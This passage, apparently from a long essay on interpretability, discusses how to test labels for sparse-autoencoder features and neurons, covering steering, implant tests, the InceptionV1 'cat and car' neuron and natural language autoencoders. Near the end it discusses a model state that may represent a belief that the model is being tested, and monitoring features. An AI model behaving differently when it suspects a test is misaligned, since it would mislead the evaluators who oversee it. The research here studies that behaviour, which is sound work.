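Strong steering can produce effects that neither a feature's activations nor its gradient would predict. When Guo and colleagues steered by an amount scaled to each feature's highest observed activation, the gradient almost always gave the correct direction of the effect. At five times that amount, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. For more modest edits, using the gradient to choose which features to ablate takes little compute. In every model and task, sets of features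 chosen this way had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation.

### Labels that describe the output

If a feature's inputs and effects can differ, a label may need to describe both. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires on sentences about business and finance, but raising its activation makes the model write about war. Together, the two observations suggest that the feature relates to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which a label based on only one of them would miss.

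Researchers have tried two ways of writing a label from the model's output. One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score next tokens, to find the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. The other holds the feature at a high value on 32 random prompts and finds the tokens whose scores change most. In both cases, a language model turns the list into a label. Neither method requires searching a large body of text for examples that activate the feature.

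Gur-Arieh and colleagues then ran two tests on about 12,000 features from four language models. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that fit the label and five neutral ones, and the label passed if the fitting sentences activated the feature more on average. For the output test, they generated texts while steering with the feature and with two random others, and a language model had to pick which of the three sets matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

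Labels written from activating examples did better on the input test than labels written from the output, which did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Labels based on activating examples and both output methods beat those from any one method alone on both tests, except in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. There, a pipeline that writes several candidate labels and keeps the one with the best simulation score did best on the input test.

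Both tests are fairly lenient. A label passes the input test if the average activation is higher by any amount. The output test uses steering, so a label that passes may describe what the feature does when steered strongly rather than at its ordinary values. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fixed how much the steered predictions could differ from the normal ones, which makes the comparison between features fairer but does not keep each feature within its natural range.

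This makes a failed implant test harder to interpret. If the feature in their example had the label "war", sentences about battles might well not activate it, and the label would look wrong even though it correctly describes the output. A tester needs to know whether a label is meant to describe the feature's inputs or its output. The output can also suggest what to implant. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-based labels to find inputs that activate some supposedly "dead" features, which no known input had activated.

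### Checking labels against known attributes

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) chose a task for which earlier research had identified the information GPT-2 Small uses. The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary", using three attributes of the sentence: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first.

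Because every sentence follows this template, Makelov and colleagues could compute a feature for each attribute directly. If $\mathbf{a}$ is the activation at some point in the network, the feature for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation over sentences with that answer, minus the average over all sentences:

$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a}\mid \text{answer is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a}]$$

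Subtracting $\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}}$ and adding the matching feature for Alice should make the model behave as if the sentence had named Alice. To check this, Makelov and colleagues ran the sentence with Alice in place of Mary, copied the resulting activation into the original run, and counted how often this edit and the feature edit led to the same prediction.

They then tried the same edits with SAE features, removing one and adding one. In one version, they chose the features that brought the activation closest to that of the Alice sentence, and in the other, the features whose firing best matched the names by F1 score, which amounts to trusting the labels. They also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed, because an edit that replaces nearly everything would succeed without showing that the SAE had separated the attributes.

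Standard SAEs did markedly worse than the computed features. Two newer designs came close, especially when Makelov and colleagues chose the features freely. So a feature whose label had a high F1 often worked, but it was not always the best one. These SAEs were trained on the template sentences themselves. Standard SAEs trained on general web text, as SAEs with published labels usually are, did worse still.

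### Raising a feature and looking for the concept

With an image generator, researchers can run an implant test backwards by raising a feature and looking for the concept in the picture. David Bau and colleagues did this in *GAN Dissection* (2018) with a generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator. They found units whose activity overlapped with trees or doors in the generated pictures. Switching off the tree units removed trees. Raising the door units added doors, but the effect depended on the rest of the picture, and doors appeared mostly where they made sense, such as on a building and not in the sky.

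*ESSI* (Baker, 2026) applies the idea to a modern generator, SDXL-Turbo, and 20 kinds of object, such as horses and sandwiches. It starts from the concept and looks for matching SAE features. It outlines the object in generated pictures and ranks the features by how much more they fire on that object than on others. It then keeps the smallest set that lets a simple classifier tell the object from its background almost as well as it could with all the features. Baker suppressed each set in pictures of the object and raised it in pictures of other things.

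When removing an object, a method that chose the edit strength automatically made the object unrecognisable to an image classifier in 68% of pictures. Tuning the strength by generating pictures raised this to 83%. The classifier still recognised about 99% of the other objects, so the edits were quite specific. An earlier method, SAeUron, reached 94% but needed about 9,000 times as much computation to find its features.

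These edits go further than ablation, because the tuned version always pushed the features past zero into negative values, which SAE features never take naturally. As with strong steering, a successful removal therefore shows that the features can suppress horses, but not that the generator normally relies on them to draw horses.

The automatic method aimed for an edit strong enough that at most 5% of the patches that had registered as the object in the edited layer still did. But the object still appeared in about a third of the finished pictures. The prompt still named it, and Baker points out that the prompt and later layers can restore a concept after an edit.

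The evidence for insertion is weaker. Baker divides the change in the classifier's score for the added object by the average change for the other 19 objects. ESSI's ratio was between 1.6 and 2.6, depending on the strength. The ratio doesn't distinguish a rise in score from a fall, and it doesn't measure how often the object appeared. A count of the pictures in which people or a classifier can find the object would be more comparable to the removal results.

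### Features with the same name

Researchers who find a "dog" feature in two SAEs may assume that ablating either one would do the same thing. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested how far the effect of an ablation carries over between SAEs that differ only in the random seed used for training. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, on layers of the image networks DINOv2 and SigLIP, and paired their features by how closely their directions agreed. For each pair, Li ablated one feature, then the other, and compared the resulting changes in output, $\boldsymbol\delta$ and $\boldsymbol\delta'$:

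$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \boldsymbol\delta' - \boldsymbol\delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \boldsymbol\delta \rVert^2}$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. A partner with the same effect at half the strength would barely pass. The pass rates in the three settings were 12%, 41% and 70%. When Li shuffled the partners, no pair passed.

Li also named a feature after an object category if outlines of such objects covered at least half of the feature's activation on two separate sets of images. Both features got a name in 231 pairs, and the names matched in 230 of them. However, 29 of those 230 pairs failed the ablation test.

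Li draws no conclusion from the names, because more than nine in ten features had no name and the named pairs reuse a small number of features. The 29 pairs are examples of features with the same name and clearly different effects, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how often this happens. The names are also coarse, so two features called "person" could fire on different parts of the body.

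A finer comparison of activations did much better. Li measured how similarly the two features in a pair fired across the patches of the images. A cut-off on this measure alone mispredicted the outcome of the ablation test for only 41 to 57 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Detailed activations therefore predict effects well, though not perfectly, for features whose directions already roughly agree. In one pair, the two features made nearly the same contribution to the edited layer but still had different effects on the output, and the difference persisted on new images.

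### Where input tests and output tests agree

The two kinds of test can give matching results, as they do for the agreement features in Pythia, or conflict in several ways. For example, the reputation feature from the first section has a clear effect but no simple description in terms of inputs.

| What the feature responds to | What changing it does | A label that fits both |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the subject is singular or plural | Swapping natural values swaps the verb | "Grammatical number, used to choose the verb" |
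| Unknown names, imperfectly | Little at natural values; much more abstention under strong steering | "More active on unknown names"; its use is unproven |
| Business and finance | Promotes words about war | "War, in business contexts" |
| Nothing simple | Promotes words about reputation | "Promotes words about reputation" |

Interchange at natural values can distinguish the first two rows if there are enough pairs to tell a small effect from no effect. Implant tests alone cannot, because both features respond to roughly what their labels describe. Steering alone cannot either, because strong steering changes the behaviour in both cases.

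## Whether behaviour should count for more than the name

When a feature fires on something its label does not cover, a researcher can change the label or find a reason to set the result aside. The argument for changing the label has four steps:

1. A label is a hypothesis about when a feature fires.
2. Several labels can fit the same top-activating examples.
3. Only the feature's behaviour on new inputs can separate those labels.
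4. So where a label and the behaviour conflict, the researcher should change the label.

Leavitt and Morcos asked for hypotheses that an experiment could refute, and OpenAI's simulation score treats a label as a set of predictions. Bouanani and colleagues found a clear case in which two labels, "spider" and "spider web", both described one feature's top photographs, and they used generated pictures of each to tell the labels apart. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, repeat OpenAI's warning that a label may capture only a correlation and fail on different data.

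The word "only" in step 3 is slightly too strong. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) traces which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output. Such evidence can favour one label before anyone tries a new input. But if the connections suggested "spider web" and the feature then fired on spiders without webs, the connections would be a poor reason to keep the label.

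None of these works draws the conclusion in step 4, which is an inference from the other three steps. The inference also assumes that the test was sound and that people use labels to predict what a feature will do. A false label matters little to someone who uses it only to refer to a feature in conversation.

### The neuron for cats and cars

InceptionV1 is an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes an early description of one of its neurons, 4e:55, which responds to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". The neuron became the textbook example of polysemanticity after a 2020 paper that Nick Cammarata co-wrote. The usual explanation was superposition.

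Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected that explanation on 15 October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis. The newsletter thezvi quotes his account of the neuron. He opened a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times, spent a few seconds wondering what single thing they might have in common, and decided it was a V shape. A cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both have one.

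Other images fit this reading. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also fires on the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that it also fires on fox faces and V-shaped flames. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it does not fire on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

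"V shape" is a better prediction than "cats and cars", which gives no reason to expect a response to a pool table, but it is still imprecise. A dobermann has a long, narrow face and often pointed ears, so someone who knew only that the neuron detects "pointy objects", as Hindustan Times puts it, might well have expected it to fire. The label needs to specify the angle and size of the Vs that count. The cat legs in the old description are another difficulty, because two legs form a V in some poses and run parallel in others. If the neuron detects Vs, only some pictures of cat legs should activate it.

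HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. Both sides therefore accept that cats and cars activate the neuron, and disagree only about whether the V shape is the reason. The two labels imply the same response to most photographs of cats and cars, so more such photographs will not help to choose between them.

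### Implants that would separate the readings

There are at least three readings to test. The neuron might detect cats and, separately, cars. It might detect any V. Or it might detect the pointed front of a solid object, which would fit Cammarata's claim that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred "generalized pose neurons", each of which detects a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share. A V drawn on a wall has no pose, so it should activate the neuron under the second reading but not under the third.

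| Implant | Cat or car | Any V | Pointed front of an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face with folded ears and a rounded outline | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| Rounded car seen from straight ahead | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| V drawn in thin lines on a wall | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| Paper plane seen from the front corner | Silent | Fires | Fires |
| Ball of the same size | Silent | Silent | Silent |

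The pool table and the bullet train already count against "cat or car". But if those photographs helped suggest the V shape, they can't independently test it, so new objects such as the paper plane would be better evidence. The tester should also check that the network still recognises the rounded cat as a cat. If it doesn't, a lack of response to it would fit all three readings.

The neuron may well respond partly to the shape and partly to the object. To measure this, a researcher can make four pictures: a cat's face with a V-shaped outline, the same face with a round outline, and a plain grey object with each outline. Averaged over many hosts, the quantity of interest is

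$$I = (f_{\text{cat, V}} - f_{\text{cat, round}}) - (f_{\text{grey, V}} - f_{\text{grey, round}})$$

If the V has the same effect on everything, $I$ is about zero. Suppose instead that the four averages, in the order of the formula, are 4.0, 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5. The V then raises activation by 3.0 on a cat and by 1.0 on a grey object, so $I$ is 2.0. The label "V shape" would be correct but incomplete, because two-thirds of the V's effect on cats would depend on the picture showing a cat.

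Testing whether round shapes inhibit the neuron requires a different set-up. InceptionV1 turns negative values into zero, so adding a ball to an empty scene gives zero whether the ball has no effect on the neuron or strongly suppresses it. Adding the ball to a picture that already activates the neuron, or reading the value before the network cuts it off at zero, would distinguish the two cases.

### Neel Nanda's objections

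Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks that its definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

A unifying description can be too loose, because almost any two things have something in common if the describer can choose how abstract to be. Cats and cars, for example, are both symmetrical, and people own both. Implants offer a way to tell a useful description from an empty one. A useful description predicts firing on things that the old names do not cover, and no firing on cats and cars that lack the shared property. "Things people own" would fail because people own teapots, but a teapot would not cause firing. In another of Cammarata's examples, a language-model neuron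 fired mostly on "pr" but also on strings of seemingly random characters from web addresses. When he decoded the strings, they contained "pr" words, so the description passed a test on inputs where nobody could have seen the answer by looking.

Nanda's point about polysemantic examples is harder to answer. Cammarata explains most apparent polysemanticity by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect further, related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This history explains why one neuron detects all three, but no single property of the text covers them, so a tester who implants only words containing "iy" will miss "do it yourself". To predict when the neuron activates, the label needs to list all three, much as it would for a neuron with several unrelated meanings.

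Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with one meaning depends on what counts as one meaning and on how far to include weak activations. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, where a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's range. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. OpenAI's 2023 project put the interpretable share in GPT-2 XL at 1.7%, but the newsletter thezvi points out that the two figures are not directly comparable.

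Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with newer tools and judged about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons to have one main meaning. The model's weights did not change between the two counts, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, better descriptions and a different standard. Because such a count depends heavily on who describes the neurons, there is good reason to store their activations on a given set of inputs, which are the same whoever describes them.

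Other evidence is mixed. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that SAEs could split some polysemantic neurons in the network's early layers into parts that each came closer to having a single meaning. This fits the older view but does not refute Cammarata's, because an SAE might also split a true V detector into "V on a cat" and "V on a car". In the essay's technical companion paper, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They sort neurons by their role in the network's circuits and treat the similarity of the activating texts as secondary.

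According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, even if some of its behaviour makes sense. The newspaper gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that does something different when it fires together with a neuron for socks. An implant test of one feature could prove the label "V shape" correct without revealing such an interaction.

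### What people need names for

Nobody can browse millions of activation records, so an engineer who wants to know whether any feature concerns deception has to search for a word. People also need words to discuss a feature with a colleague, and an auditor needs them to read a warning. A flawed name can still serve many of these purposes. Researchers used "the cat and car neuron" to refer to 4e:55 for six years without confusion. These uses are a reason to have names, but not to trust a name once the feature has behaved in a way that doesn't match it.

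A stronger objection is that people have to put a record of behaviour into words before they can use it. "Fires on pool tables and bullet trains, silent on snails" is also made of names, and "V shape" is a summary of such a list. Researchers also can't use a bare list to predict the response to a paper plane, because no one has tested paper planes. They need a general description to predict responses to new inputs. When a label fails, they therefore need a better label, and step 4 of the argument is sound only if it allows for this.

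The history of 4e:55 suggests keeping the raw examples as well. Cammarata found the V shape by looking again at images that had been available for years. If researchers had kept only the words "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", nobody could have seen the common outline. For such cases, he advises asking how one would describe the neuron without groups of nouns, which pushes the describer towards shapes, poses and relations.

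A person can also know what a feature responds to without a good name for it. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured the two abilities separately, using SAE features from six image networks. They showed people a synthetic image that activates the feature, nine photographs on which it fires strongly, and heatmaps of where it fires on each. In one task, people saw a new photograph and clicked where they thought the feature would fire. In the other, they wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people.

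Colin and colleagues score a click by its rank among all the points of the new photograph's heatmap. If $p$ is the share of points with a lower value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ is the same share for the average value, a click above the average scores

$$s = 0.5 + 0.5\cdot\frac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu}$$

A click at the average value scores 0.5, which counts as chance. If the average lies at the 70th percentile and the click at the 85th, the score is 0.75. Descriptions get two scores. *Plausibility* is CLIP's measure of the similarity between the words and crops of the nine photographs, and *agreement* is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

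| Network | Click score (%; chance 50) | Plausibility (chance 0.19) | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Networks whose features people could locate also tended to have features that people could describe. Across six networks, the click score correlates at 0.84 with plausibility and at 0.82 with agreement. This counts in favour of names, since being able to describe a feature seems to go with some ability to predict it. But with only six networks, the 95% interval for the 0.84 correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.98. The correlations are also between averages, so they may not hold for individual features. Colin and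 colleagues show some features that people could locate but not describe well, and others that they could describe but not locate.

People felt most confident about the features of DINOv2, which came last on clicks and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Some individual features also received confident but inaccurate names. Finding a label obvious is therefore weak evidence that it is correct.

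Neither the plausibility score nor the click test can replace implanting a known concept. The plausibility score compares a description with the same top examples that people saw, so "spider" would probably look plausible for a feature that responds to webs. The click test is stricter because it uses a new photograph, but it shows where the feature fires, not whether it would fire if the concept were absent.

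Colin and colleagues also showed that a test of behaviour can be too easy. In an older prediction test, people saw images that strongly activate a feature, then chose which of two new images would activate it. The researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the activation range, which carry almost no information about the feature. People should then have been right 50% of the time, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently because they could rule out one of the two new images.

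### Names that limit the test

A tester usually decides what to implant by reading the label, so the behaviour that is supposed to correct the label is observed only on inputs chosen because of it. Someone who started with "cats and cars" would have added cats and cars to street scenes, used a suitcase as a control, and found that the label passed. They would have had no reason to try a pool table.

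This objection weakens any claim that behaviour is a neutral test of a label, but testers can reduce the problem. Tian and colleagues generate test texts from a feature's activating examples without using its label. A second person can look at the examples before seeing the label and propose a rival one, which the tester then implants alongside the original. Running thousands of ordinary inputs and looking at the moderate activations also helps, because things like pool tables are more likely to turn up there.

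Tests that use inputs written from a description can confirm part of what a neuron responds to without showing that the description is complete. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents describe neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using the descriptions, a judge model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, and agents could write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The second result is good evidence that the descriptions name something that drives the neurons, but the agents could have done just as well if a neuron had a second meaning that its description left out. The judge's task was also relatively easy because the negatives were random text.

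Any test is also finite. Suppose a researcher implants 100 different objects without a V and the neuron fires on none of them. The 95% upper limit on the true rate of false alarms is the rate $r$ for which $(1-r)^{100} = 0.05$, or about 3%. At that rate, 50,000 photographs of similar objects could still produce about 1,500 false alarms. The limit applies only to objects like those the researcher sampled, not to X-rays, cartoons, or pictures designed to fool the network.

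These limits apply equally to untested labels. If 100 implants are too few to establish "V shape", twenty top photographs are certainly too few to establish "cats and cars". A finite test cannot justify replacing one overconfident name with another.

### A sentence that identifies a state without describing it

*Natural language autoencoders*, or NLAs, take reliance on names much further. Researchers at Anthropic introduced them in 2026. As Šekrst and Geld describe the method, one modified copy of a language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ into a few short fragments of English. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only that text and tries to rebuild the vector as $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$. Training pushes the two vectors together, and the score is the share of variance that survives the round trip:

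$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation, so a reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0. The NLAs for three Claude models score between about 0.6 and 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld argue that this score measures whether a sentence contains enough information to pick out the activation, not whether what it says about the activation is true. They imagine a description which says that the state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that its role is to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. If someone replaced the second with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording moved the rebuilt vector.

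A true description and a false one can receive the same score. Suppose the activation is (3, 4). If the true description leads to (3, 3) and the false one to (3, 5), both miss by a distance of 1.

Anthropic's own measurements partly support the argument. When its researchers removed single claims from NLA descriptions, removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more than removing false ones, so the score depends partly on accuracy. But removing a false claim on a related topic did more damage than removing a false claim on an unrelated one. False claims on the right topic therefore helped the reconstruction, as Šekrst and Geld would expect if the score rewards closeness. The rate of invented claims also stayed flat during training. However, all the claims in this experiment were about the input text. No one has measured how false claims about what the model is doing affect the reconstruction,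 and Šekrst and Geld worry most about claims of that kind.

The main evidence on the other side comes from editing the descriptions. While a model was writing a couplet, the NLA text indicated that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", rebuilt a vector from each version of the text, and steered the model with the difference. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, so the words connect to something it uses. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but they credit the steering, which tests use, rather than the reconstruction score. That score would have been just as high for any wrong word that led to the same vector.

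Their distinction also explains how the name "the cat and car neuron" could stay in use for so long. A description can fix what people are talking about without describing it accurately. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of a stick in Paris, whose length once fixed what "one metre" meant without explaining what a metre is.

A feature label is easier to check than an NLA sentence because the label covers many inputs, while the sentence describes one activation on one input. Testing the sentence requires working out what it implies about other inputs. For example, one NLA claim is that a model believes somebody is testing it. When Anthropic's researchers made prompts more realistic, the measured awareness changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state tracking artificial wording or benchmark formatting would have changed in the same way.

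A state that seems to represent the model's belief that it is being tested might instead track formatting. To help separate the two, a researcher could write an ordinary-looking conversation containing a stray note that reveals a test, and a stiffly formatted prompt with convincing signs that a real customer sent it. The state should be stronger in the conversation if it represents the belief, and stronger in the formatted prompt if it tracks formatting. Stiff formatting might also make the model suspect a test, so the signs of a real customer would have to be strong enough to overcome that suspicion.

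### Keeping the label with its test record

The objections do not rescue a label that has failed a sound test, but they do show why nobody should try to work without labels. The sensible course is to keep the label as a working summary and attach the tests behind it and the range of inputs they cover. For 4e:55, the entry could look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Label | "V shape, as on a cat's face or a car seen at an angle" |
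| Earlier label | "Cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" |
| Fires on | Cat and fox faces, car fronts, pool-table corner, nose of a bullet train, V-shaped flames |
| Silent on | Dobermann's face, snail's shell |
| Unsettled | Drawn Vs; cats and cars without a V; cat legs in different poses |
| Scope | One neuron in InceptionV1, on photographs |

The earlier label stays so that people searching for "cat" still find the neuron, and the next tester can start with the row for unsettled cases. A full entry would also include the images, the activation on each, and the result of any test of whether the model uses the feature.

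InceptionV1 has an older example of a label with this kind of support. *Curve Detectors*, an article in the online journal Distill, claims that certain neurons respond to curves and have no meaningful secondary function. The article classifies images at different levels of activation, not just the highest. Weak activations came from edges and angles, which the article regards as a natural extension of how the network detects curves, and it concludes that any secondary function "would need to be rare". Readers can therefore see what evidence supports the claim and what would refute it.

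A description should state the activation range it covers, because it can be accurate for strong activations and poor for weak ones. Cammarata's "Titanic" neuron, for example, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Tigges and colleagues found that they could describe stronger activations more precisely and that the model depended on them more. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied raised the model's prediction error, or loss, by only 2.9%, which suggests that a description of the strong activations covers most of what matters to the model's predictions.

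That result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured what share of neurons each of 23 open models had to keep active per token to limit the rise in error to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share was 37.9% for the smallest model and 21.5% for the largest, compared with 7.8% in the model that Tigges and colleagues tested. A label that describes only a neuron's strongest few per cent of activations would therefore leave out many activations that these models need. The entry should name the model and the activation range, and a researcher who reuses the label elsewhere should test it again.

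Keeping full records for millions of features would take far too much work. Researchers can mark most labels "untested" and run implant tests only on the few that a decision depends on, such as those for the features behind a safety monitor. When a new result conflicts with one of these tested labels, the tester should first check that the implant worked. If it did, the tester should change the label and record in its entry the input that refuted the old one.
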